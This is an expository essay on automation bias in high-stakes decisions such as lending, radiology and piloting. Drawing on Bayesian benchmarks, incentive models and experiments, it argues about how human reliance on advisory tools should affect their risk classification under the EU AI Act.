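# Automation bias in high-stakes decisions and how reliance should affect the classification of advisory AI tools

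## Automated advice, human sign-off and risk classes

Automation bias is the tendency to give the output of an automated system more weight than the available evidence warrants. Psychologists described it in the 1990s, mainly in airline pilots. More recently, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey advised by experts from more than thirty countries, found evidence of it in decisions that people make with AI, including medical diagnosis. The bias matters to law because some laws treat systems that only advise more lightly than systems that decide, and this lighter treatment makes most sense if the person who receives the advice really does decide.

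### A loan officer and a ranked list

A loan officer might start the morning with forty applications on her screen, ranked by software from least to most likely to default. Each applicant's name appears with a score and a recommendation to "approve" or "refuse". She can open the applicant's file, but she can't see how the software arrived at the score. She clicks one of two buttons to approve or refuse each loan, and the bank acts on her choice.

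*Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter on credit cards that the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, wrote for its bank examiners, calls a consumer's credit score a "numerical snapshot" of estimated risk at one point in time. In application scoring, one of the simpler kinds, the model adds up points for facts on the form, such as income, length of employment and time at the current address. FICO scores, the best-known American scores, traditionally run from 300 to 850 and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their payments in the next 24 months.

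That order is the ranking. Twelfth place is better than thirteenth, but the gap between them may be trivial, and an applicant who ranks high in a bad batch may still fail to repay. To turn the ranking into a recommendation, the bank needs a cut-off score, with approval recommended above it and refusal below it. Each bank sets its own cut-off according to how much risk it will accept, so the same score can lead to an "approve" at one bank and a "refuse" at another.

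It is common for a loan officer not to see how a score was calculated. The FDIC lists the confidentiality of most scoring details as a disadvantage of scores from credit bureaus, the companies that hold consumers' credit records. The same chapter describes how an error can go unnoticed. Some banks did not report their customers' credit limits to the bureaus, and when the limit is missing, a model may use the customer's highest past balance instead. Suppose a customer has a limit of $10,000, a highest past balance of $2,000 and a current balance of $1,800. She is using 18% of her available credit, but with the substitute figure she appears to be using 90%, and her score drops. The loan officer sees a low score and the word "refuse", and nothing on the screen shows that the credit limit was missing.

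Software like this is an advisory tool, meaning it gives a score, ranking or recommendation while a person formally makes the decision. The officer's click is the sign-off, the formal human approval that turns the tool's output into a decision. If she approves an applicant marked "refuse", or the reverse, her decision is an override. In lending, a high-side override means refusing someone the system would accept, and a low-side override means accepting someone the system would refuse, according to the Open Risk Manual, an online reference on risk management.

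Banks and their supervisors watch overrides closely, for good reason. The FDIC considered well-designed models usually more reliable than subjective judgement. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that the way lenders use overrides could result in unlawful discrimination, and adds that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own credit policy. This scrutiny also means that an override is recorded in a tracking report and someone may later ask the officer to explain it, while agreement with the tool usually needs no explanation.

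### The cockpit research

By the 1990s flight computers calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated, and detected and diagnosed malfunctions. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what this did to the people in the seats. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, used the name automation bias for errors that people make when they rely on automated cues as a shortcut, in place of actively seeking and weighing information. They divided the errors into two types. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. The loan officer commits the former when she refuses a sound applicant on a faulty score, and the latter when she approves an application with an obvious sign of fraud in the file because no warning appeared.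 (Where justified trust ends and bias begins is a harder matter, which the next section takes up.)

An obvious objection is that people miss things even without a computer. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, Skitka tested this with eighty students and a simplified flight simulation. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge ran into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

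Over 100 events, the aid was silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Asked afterwards how often the aid had been right, they estimated about 82%, below the true figure of 94%, so they did not follow it because they overestimated its accuracy.

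The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. But the aid also produced a kind of mistake that had hardly existed before, which makes advisory tools awkward to regulate. A bank's loan book may clearly improve after it buys advisory software, but the applicants whom the software misjudges may still be worse off than they were under an officer who read every file.

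Students with nothing at stake are very different from loan officers. The students' instruments were also always right, whereas a loan officer's file supports more than one reading. She learns of a mistaken approval months later, when the borrower stops paying, and usually never learns of a mistaken refusal, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. People who neglect a check that takes one glance and gives a certain answer would probably not be much more diligent about one that takes twenty minutes and gives a doubtful answer, though the flight simulation doesn't establish this.

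Professional pilots also made automation bias errors in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The researchers tried to reduce these errors by making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt their own sense of accountability double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found that pattern only when they reanalyzed the data, and it may only show that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible.

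*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) recounts that pilots in the study justified shutting down an engine by recalling several indicators that had confirmed a fire, although those indicators had never appeared. The pilots seem to have filled in the evidence that should have accompanied the decision. A loan officer's written reasons may likewise not prove that she weighed a case for herself, because she could sincerely believe them and still have arrived at them after the fact.

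### What automation leaves to people

A decade before the cockpit studies, Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a human check on a machine might be weaker than it looks. She was writing mostly about process plants, where computers had taken over routine control and operators stood by for emergencies. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases.

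These cases call for the most skill, and automation removes the daily practice that maintains it. Physical control gets clumsier without use. Knowledge also declines, because people retrieve well only what they retrieve often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. The 2026 safety report cites a recent example from medicine, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with it.

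Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system can be "an impossible task" for its operator. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster and more precisely, the operator cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge also doubted that paperwork could keep operators attentive. Plants made them keep a log of readings, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

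Bainbridge's concerns apply unevenly to lending. Checking in real time is mostly not a problem, because a loan officer can put an application aside, telephone the applicant and return to it later, unless her employer expects forty decisions in a morning. Loss of skill remains a problem. If the software settles the clear cases and the officer judges only the borderline ones, she no longer sees the steady run of ordinary applications from which loan officers learned what a sound borrower looks like. She also still has to decide whether to trust the software when she disagrees with it. The file looks fine to her, but it has a low score that she cannot inspect, and she knows that the bank bought the software because it predicts default better than its officers do. Bainbridge's remedy was that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods, and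 work at a speed, that the person can follow, even where that is technically second best.

### What a risk class changes

A decision is high-stakes if errors in it seriously harm someone's money, health, liberty or opportunities. Mortgage decisions are an example, because a wrong refusal can deprive a family of a home. "High-risk" is a legal term for the class of AI systems that carries the heaviest duties short of prohibition under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. High-stakes decisions and high-risk systems often go together, but not always. An officer who refuses a mortgage without any software makes a high-stakes decision that the Act does not regulate, while a tool that assesses creditworthiness can be high-risk even if the loan is a small one for a washing machine.

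Classing an advisory tool as high-stakes places it under the kind of duties that lawmakers attach to systems whose errors do serious harm. The AI Act assigns these duties to providers and deployers, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls developers and users. The developer of the loan software would have to test it and deal with its foreseeable risks before selling it. It would also have to write documentation that a regulator can check, design the tool so that a person can understand its limits and override it, and keep collecting evidence on how it performs in use. The bank would have to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and monitor the tool in its own branches. The loan officer could still use the same ranked list.

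The Act's outright bans are separate from its duties for high-risk uses, and a recent amendment set different start dates for the two. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates appear in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include creditworthiness assessment, start on 2 December 2027, so a European bank can use its loan software without meeting them until then.

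Such duties would be partly familiar to banks. In its chapter, the FDIC already told examiners to expect banks to understand their scoring models thoroughly, validate them regularly and act when their performance deteriorates. But its main concern was the safety of the bank, alongside compliance with consumer law. A bank sees losses when its model approves bad borrowers, but it will probably never notice the revenue it loses when the model rejects good ones, who each go without a loan. A lender's own interest in accurate scores therefore covers only part of the harm, which is one reason to consider legal duties. Those duties also cost money, and a risk class drawn too widely would impose them on software that has no effect on anyone's loan.

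Suppose the loan officer signs off on 5,000 applications in a year and follows the tool's recommendation in 4,900 of them. On paper, a person made every decision and the tool only advised. That description is accurate if she read the files and came to the same view. But if she would have followed whatever the tool recommended, the software in effect made the decisions. The bank's log would look the same in both cases. They differ in reliance, meaning how far a decision depends on the tool's output, judged by what the person would have decided with different advice or none. When a person signs off but nearly always follows the tool, should the law class the tool as if it had decided?

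## When following a machine counts as automation bias

A loan officer who follows her software in 4,900 of 5,000 cases may be relying on it heavily, but she isn't necessarily biased, because the software may be good enough to justify that reliance. To call her biased, we need a standard for how much weight the advice deserved.

Many definitions of automation bias refer to evidence that contradicts the machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users who rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make such evidence a requirement. By their definition, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts it. The evidence counts only if someone with the right training could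 recognise the conflict with proper effort. If an unreasonable caseload leaves a loan officer no time to check for conflicting evidence, her mistake falls outside the definition, but the applicant still loses the loan and she depends on the tool just as much. A bank could therefore have little automation bias in this sense and still leave most of its decisions to software.

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person follows a tool without checking the contrary evidence, and strong when she has seen that evidence and follows the tool anyway. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of the tool's score, without opening the file, shows weak automation bias. If she reads the file, judges the applicant creditworthy and still refuses because of the score, the bias is strong.

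### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms describe how people respond to automated advice. The tests below apply to an officer who has just refused an applicant the tool marked "refuse", except the last, which applies to an officer who has stopped using the tool.

| Term | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Giving a tool's output too much weight | Did the output move her further than its accuracy and the other evidence justified? |
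| Automation complacency | Monitoring an automated system too little | Does she miss problems that she would catch if she did the task by hand? |
| Anchoring | The pull of a first number on a later estimate | Would a number that she knew to be random also have moved her? |
| Trust | An attitude towards the tool | Does she expect it to be right, whatever she then does? |
| Algorithm appreciation | Giving advice more weight because an algorithm produced it | Would the same advice from a person have moved her less? |
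| Algorithm aversion | Avoiding an algorithm, typically after seeing it err | Did she drop it after a mistake although it still outperforms the alternative? |

Complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both and found complacency where several tasks compete for a person's attention. An officer who never opens the file could be showing complacency, weak automation bias or both. Popular writing sometimes uses the term differently. Knowable Magazine, in an article on radiology, uses "complacency" for trusting an AI system that has missed something on a scan, which cockpit researchers would call an omission error.

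Anchoring can occur even when a person doesn't believe the number's source is informative. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, treats it as a separate effect from automation bias. The two are hard to tell apart in a single case. A pathologist who estimates 30% tumour cells, sees the AI's figure of 50% and settles on 40% may be anchored, or may be sensibly averaging the two estimates.

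People can also follow a tool that they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Their reliance comes more from the institution's incentives than from any bias in the judge.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion in 2015, and Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation in 2019. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls it unsettled whether the source of advice matters at all. It cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice lowered accuracy under either label. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game that suggests the source does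 matter. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advised to do so by what was labelled as an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

### The Bayesian benchmark

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate whether people give a tool "more weight than the evidence warrants". It compares them with an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, who starts from her own evidence and revises her belief by exactly as much as the tool's accuracy justifies. People who give the tool more weight than this show automation bias, and people who give it less show automation neglect.

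For a yes-or-no matter such as whether an applicant will default, the calculation needs three numbers. One is *p*, the chance of default that the officer's own evidence supports. The others are the tool's recall, meaning the share of future defaulters whom it marks "refuse", and its false positive rate, the share of good payers whom it marks "refuse". If the tool says "refuse", Bayes' rule gives:

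chance of default = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

Suppose the tool has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The bank then does better to refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds 20%.

The first applicant's file looks sound. The officer puts the chance of default at 10% and would approve the loan, but the tool marks the application "refuse". Out of 1,000 such applicants, 100 will default and 900 will repay. The tool gives the same mark to 80 of those who will default and 90 of those who will repay, so 80 of the 170 marked applicants, or 47%, will default. She should follow the tool, although her own evidence pointed the other way.

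The second applicant's file is excellent, and the officer puts the chance of default at 2%. The tool's recommendation is again "refuse". Out of 1,000 such applicants, 20 will default and 980 will repay, and the tool marks 16 of the defaulters and 98 of the repayers for refusal. Only 16 of the 114 marked applicants, or 14%, will default, so she should approve. If she refuses because of the recommendation, she shows automation bias. With this tool and these costs, she should override a "refuse" whenever her own estimate is below about 3%.

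The officer reasons correctly about the first applicant, yet 90 of every 170 people she refuses in this way would have repaid. Many researchers would record those 90 refusals as overreliance, which means accepting advice that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, and appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. All three labels depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these labels can give contradictory diagnoses. In some experiments, people with an AI aid did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, but most of their losses came from following it when it was wrong.

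Guo and colleagues measure how often a person sides with the tool when the two disagree, and compare that with how often an ideal Bayesian would. They separately measure the loss from siding with it on the wrong occasions. An officer who should follow the tool in 70 of 100 disagreements, and does follow it in 70, isn't following it too often, but she may still be following it in the wrong cases because she is bad at telling when it is right.

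The worked examples also assume that the tool's error rates hold for the applicant at hand. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer assessing an applicant whose income is irregular but legitimate. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy, without much confidence, and knows that the tool's training data contained too few gig workers. He follows the tool's warning anyway because it has generally served him well. Suppose the tool wrongly marks "refuse" on 60% of good payers in this group. If the officer puts the applicant's risk of default at 10%, the warning raises it only to 13%, and refusing the loan is a mistake. A critic could call the refusal rational because the officer trusts the tool more than himself, but his low confidence in himself doesn't make the tool more accurate about gig workers.

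Another assumption is that the tool and the officer have separate evidence. If both mark an applicant down for the same late payment, the officer shouldn't count it twice. Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays, some of them with an AI's predictions, and found that they treated the predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both came largely from the same image. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet access to its predictions did not improve their average performance. Professionals can therefore rely on a tool too little, and an investigation of advisory tools shouldn't start by assuming automation bias.

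In practice an officer may not know the tool's error rates. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that without further assumptions there is then no unique Bayesian answer to compare hers with. They showed 377 US residents photographs of faces, asked how likely each person was to be over 21, and let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's verdict. Under Bayes' rule, contrary advice moves a nearly certain person less than an unsure one, as when the loan officer moved from 10% to 47% but only from 2% to 14%. The participants did the opposite and moved furthest when the AI contradicted a judgment they had been nearly sure of. The pattern also appeared among participants who had been told how accurate the AI was.

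### Overreliance as neglect of base rates

In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) trace overreliance to ignoring the base rate, which is how common an outcome is before anyone looks at the particular case. They borrow an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a recruiter reads an impressive CV and predicts that the candidate will stay in a management job for three years, without asking how many managers in that field do. They argue that people make the same mistake when they follow an AI's advice without considering the base rate.

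A person can make this mistake in two ways. They may in effect start from even odds, whatever the real starting odds are, or they may mistake the tool's recall for the chance that its warning is true. For the second applicant, the correct chance of default is 14%. An officer who started from even odds would put it at 89%, and one who mistook recall for it would put it at 80%.

A later paper by the same group, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2026), suggests that improving accuracy alone may make overreliance worse. Someone who treats a tool's reliability as the chance that its current advice is right will see less reason to check the file as the tool improves. Consistent with this, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that a review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate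 tools than with tools whose accuracy varied.

Base-rate neglect plausibly explains some errors, but not all of them. It would push people too far towards the tool, whereas the radiologists moved too little. The officer with the gig worker could take full account of the base rate and still go wrong, because he applies an accuracy figure that doesn't hold for this applicant. Mikhaylova and colleagues reanalysed data on forensic decisions and found that the same person may use the biased reasoning in some cases and not in others, so one biased decision is weak evidence that the person is generally biased.

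### Three hard cases

If automation bias means giving advice unwarranted weight, the officer shows it when she refuses the second applicant without opening the file, even if that applicant would have defaulted. Researchers often count it differently. In a pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 specialists made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample with AI help. They dropped their own estimate for a conflicting AI one 67 times, which improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias. That count is a convenient measure of harm but a poor definition of the bias, because the same habit may have produced all 67 changes. Unchecked approval is also not always a fault. If reading the file would take an hour and almost never change the decision on a small loan,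 the officer may reasonably skip it.

A harder case is a tool that outperforms every available human. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the view that such a tool's verdict should replace the user's own reasons entirely. The argument for it rests on the track record. If the tool is right more often than the user, then mixing in her own judgement risks lowering accuracy. Lange prefers that she treat the verdict as a strong reason among others. She would defer by default, but hold back in four situations:

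- the case lies outside the domain in which the tool has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- an equally reliable source disagrees;
- she has evidence that the tool plausibly did not consider.

The worked examples support Lange up to a point. A tool can beat the officer on average and she can still be right to approve the applicant with the excellent file. But she has to be able to recognise such cases. If her overrides are worse than the tool's advice, she would do better to follow it every time, and that would not be automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement for their radiologists sent most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. If a person is right to follow the tool every time, her sign-off doesn't make the decisions more accurate. Her reliance is rational but also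 complete, so a law that depends on who really decides can't test only for bias.

Some choices have several defensible answers and no fact that would settle which is best. A financial adviser may have three sound investments to choose from for a client who wants both safety and growth. The tool then has no recall or false positive rate, so the Bayesian calculation can't be done. Agarwal and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem because most of the chest conditions have no definitive test. They used the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists as their standard, but a panel of financial advisers might disagree about which investment is best.

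Guo and colleagues note that if neither the person's view nor the tool's output helps identify the right answer, people perform equally badly however much they rely on the tool. Similarly, the level of reliance doesn't affect performance when all the options are equally good. A financial adviser who lets software choose between equally good investments makes no error that the benchmark could detect, even if different advice would have led her to a different investment. But if thousands of advisers do the same, the software's developer has in effect chosen where their clients' money goes.

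### What is wrong with automation bias

On the simplest account, following a machine counts as automation bias when it leads to worse decisions. Guo and colleagues take this approach when they measure errors by the payoff people lose. On this view, the officer's lucky refusal did no harm, though the habit behind it will cause harm. Deferring to a better tool is desirable, and letting software break a tie is harmless.

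Another answer is that the fault lies in the reasoning. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a philosophical account that defines a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as Bayes' rule. By that standard, the lucky refusal is a fault whatever happens to the loan. Deferring to a better tool is acceptable as long as the user would trust it less if errors accumulated. For the three investments, one can still ask whether the adviser ignored something relevant, which is why Mikhaylova and colleagues recommend judging the reasoning when nobody can verify the answer.

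A third answer is that the person fails to meet a responsibility. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) says that the clinician should keep both the authority to decide and accountability for the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias as negligence, because the person did not take the care her role demands. They make two further arguments against strong automation bias.

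One argument from Jovchevski and colleagues concerns autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges, knows that the patient smoked heavily, and believes the nodule is suspicious, but discharges the patient because the software classified it as benign. This radiologist acts against his own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that the argument weakens if he sincerely thinks the software is more accurate than he is. They reply that he should then trust it less after repeated errors, and that workplaces that make it hard to disagree can teach people to stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

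The other argument, from the debate over autonomous weapons, is about what the decision-maker owes the person affected. Someone who decides about another person's basic interests should be able to justify the decision with reasons about that case, and the fact that the system is usually right is not such a reason. Jovchevski and colleagues find an error made by deferring to a machine more troubling than the same error made by a machine that was openly given the authority to decide.

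This argument is weaker for loans than for weapons. Few people would feel that software had insulted their dignity by refusing them credit for a washing machine, and many would prefer an accurate decision to a carefully considered one. The argument is stronger for a mortgage, particularly if the bank has assured the applicant that a person reviewed the case. The lucky refusal is still a failure on this view, because the officer had no reasons of her own to give. It is less clear whether deferring to a superior tool is a failure. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when people cannot verify the output, and that human intervention may even be undesirable. The responsibility view applies most strongly to the choice among three sound investments. The adviser can't defend her choice by saying that the software is usually right, because there is no single right answer,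 so she can justify it to the client only with reasons of her own.

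## Why people follow scores they cannot inspect

A loan officer may owe an applicant reasons of her own and still not open the file, because opening it takes time and usually changes nothing. She gains from checking only if:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is her estimate of the chance that the tool is wrong about this applicant, and *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error. *L* is the loss she would bear if the error went through, and *c* is what the check costs her. Suppose she thinks the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a check reveals half of its errors, and an error that goes through costs her €2,000. A check is then worth €50 to her on average. If it costs her €30, counting her effort and the other work she puts off, she should check.

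This assumes she bears the whole €2,000, but few employees do. If only a tenth falls on her, through a smaller bonus or an awkward talk with her manager, the check is worth €5 to her and still costs €30, so she skips it. Over 5,000 applications a year, checking every file would cost €150,000 and prevent 125 errors that would have cost €250,000, but only €25,000 of that saving would go to her.

Economists call the losses that a loan officer's decisions impose on others externalities. When she approves a borrower who defaults, most of the loss falls on the bank, which can change her incentives. When she wrongly refuses someone, the bank rarely finds out, and the applicant may pay more elsewhere or lose the flat he meant to buy. Unless she cares about him, as many loan officers presumably do, his loss doesn't affect her decision. She therefore has less reason to check a recommendation to refuse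 a loan than one to approve it.

Checking is even less worthwhile when she can't inspect the score, because she would have to rebuild the assessment from the file and might still miss the mistake. She could read a whole application without discovering that a missing credit limit had lowered the score. If only one check in ten reveals the error, a check is worth €10 even to someone who bears the full loss. The tool's opacity may then give her a sensible reason not to check it.

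More accurate tools also discourage checking. At an error rate of 5%, 1,000 recommendations contain 50 errors, and an officer who bears the full loss from errors checks every file and catches 25. If the error rate falls to 2.9%, a check is worth only €29, less than the €30 it costs, so she stops checking and all 29 errors go through, compared with 25 before. On these figures she is right to stop, since she saves €30,000 of checking and loses another €8,000 to errors, but four more applicants get bad decisions. Real officers wouldn't all stop at the same error rate, so the change would be more gradual.

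### When a check takes one glance

The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, because people also skip checks that take almost no effort. The students in the flight simulation only had to glance at another part of the screen, yet they often followed their automated aid when it was wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) concluded that people without the aid outperformed those with a highly but not perfectly reliable one. That is true for the events the aid got wrong, but not for the students' total scores.

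Some of this fits the formula. The students took part for course credit and lost nothing if they made a mistake, so *L* was close to zero. Their beliefs about the aid seem to have mattered too. In Skitka's report to NASA, students who thought the aid more often gave wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44.

But the students with the aid rated the work as difficult and as effortful as the unaided students did, and they tracked the moving target no better. If they had skipped checks to save effort, they should have found the work easier or had attention to spare for tracking. Following wrong instructions correlated most strongly (0.66) with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. A questionnaire that 39 students answered afterwards can't establish which came first, but it suggests that some people stop checking because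 they have come to see checking as the machine's job, without ever weighing the effort a check would take.

### When disagreeing is more work than agreeing

Even an officer who spots an error may have to do extra work to act on it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such work on 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers, which the participant had to mark as correct or incorrect. Some participants only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure, while others also had to type in the right value. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

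Participants who had to type the value made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after controlling for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. The extra work therefore made people more likely to accept figures, whether right or wrong. A bank that requires a written reason for every override, but none for agreement, should probably expect the same effect. Whether this is harmful depends on which kind of mistake is more serious.

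The formula can account for this if *k* stands for the cost of acting on an error once she has found it. She then checks only if *q* × *d* × (*L* − *k*) exceeds *c*. If justifying an override costs the officer €200 in effort, and she bears €200 of the loss from an error, she gains nothing by checking, however small *c* is.

Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus was worth about 7.5 pence to a participant with an average chance of winning, so the result is weak evidence about larger stakes.

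Money also can't help people catch mistakes they are unable to recognise. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a typo, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules. These rates correspond to very different values of *d* in the formula, and a misjudged credit risk is surely more like a misapplied rule than a wrong digit.

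Attitudes towards AI mattered more than the bonus. Among the participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those favourable towards AI accepted more wrong figures, and sceptics were more accurate. That would make sense if sceptics start from a higher *q*, though the survey measured general attitudes, not beliefs about this particular tool.

### Blame for going against advice

An officer who overrides a recommendation to refuse a loan also risks blame if the borrower defaults. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, a recommendation gives the decision-maker information but also becomes a reference point, so a mistake hurts her more if she made it against advice. The bank loses the same amount in a default whatever the tool recommended, but the default hurts the officer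 more if the tool recommended refusal.

Take again the bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and count the profit on a good loan as 1. The bank does best to approve anyone whose chance of default is below 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If the officer expects extra blame *b* for a default that she approved against advice, she approves a "refuse" case only when the chance of default is below:

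1 ÷ (1 + 4 + *b*)

With *b* = 5, the officer's cut-off is 10%. She therefore refuses the applicant with the excellent file, whose chance of default was 14% once she had taken the tool's warning into account, even though the right decision was to approve. Blame worth just over half the cost of a default would be enough to make her refuse.

She made no mistake about probability, since she gave the warning exactly the weight that Bayes' rule allows. The tool's output has too much influence on her decision but not on her beliefs, so a course in statistics wouldn't help her, but changing how the bank treats overrides might.

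McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such behaviour. One is institutional. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that she followed accepted practice, and a manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the pre-employment test was favourable. The other is psychological and comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the recommended action is the reference point and losses count double, the officer's cut-off drops to 11% even if nobody reviews her work.

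Decision-makers are also less likely to be blamed for wrongly turning someone down, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or how well a rejected candidate would have performed. A loan officer who refuses a loan when the tool recommends "approve" is similarly safe from blame. She is therefore likely to follow "refuse" more faithfully than "approve", and the extra mistakes will be refusals of people who would have repaid.

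In the model, blame also distorts decisions most when the officer is unsure, since an officer who is certain of the outcome has no mistake to fear. In some settings, a recommendation makes decisions worse than they would be without one, because the officer stops using what only she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that software could withhold its advice in borderline cases. The bank would lose some information, but the officer would be free to use her own.

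McLaughlin and Spiess did not test this theory with an experiment, and one experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants in the group meant to worry more about their image followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They performed worse as a result. Although they knew the advice was 85% accurate, they replaced it with answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time.

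The two accounts are compatible if people avoid whatever their audience would hold against them. An officer facing a customer may not want to look like someone who reads answers off a screen. The same officer may follow the screen when the only person judging her is a manager who reads a monthly report on overrides. Fear of blame can therefore produce too much reliance in one workplace and too little in another.

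There is only weak evidence that making the officer feel responsible for the outcome solves the problem. In the simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, holding pilots accountable did not significantly reduce their errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes a similar result from an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Stressing their responsibility did not make them check more thoroughly, but telling them that the AI could make mistakes did. In the formula, the warning raises *q*, while a reminder of responsibility may leave *L* unchanged, because the participants stood to lose no more than before.

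### Whether it helps to see inside

If opacity discourages checking, showing people how a tool works should lead them to check it more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. All participants in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which attached a dollar value to each feature of an apartment, such as its size. The formula used two features for some participants and eight for others.

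The first experiment ended with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screens. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. On ordinary apartments, people followed the simple, visible formula no more closely than the complex black box, although following the model would have worked better than adjusting it.

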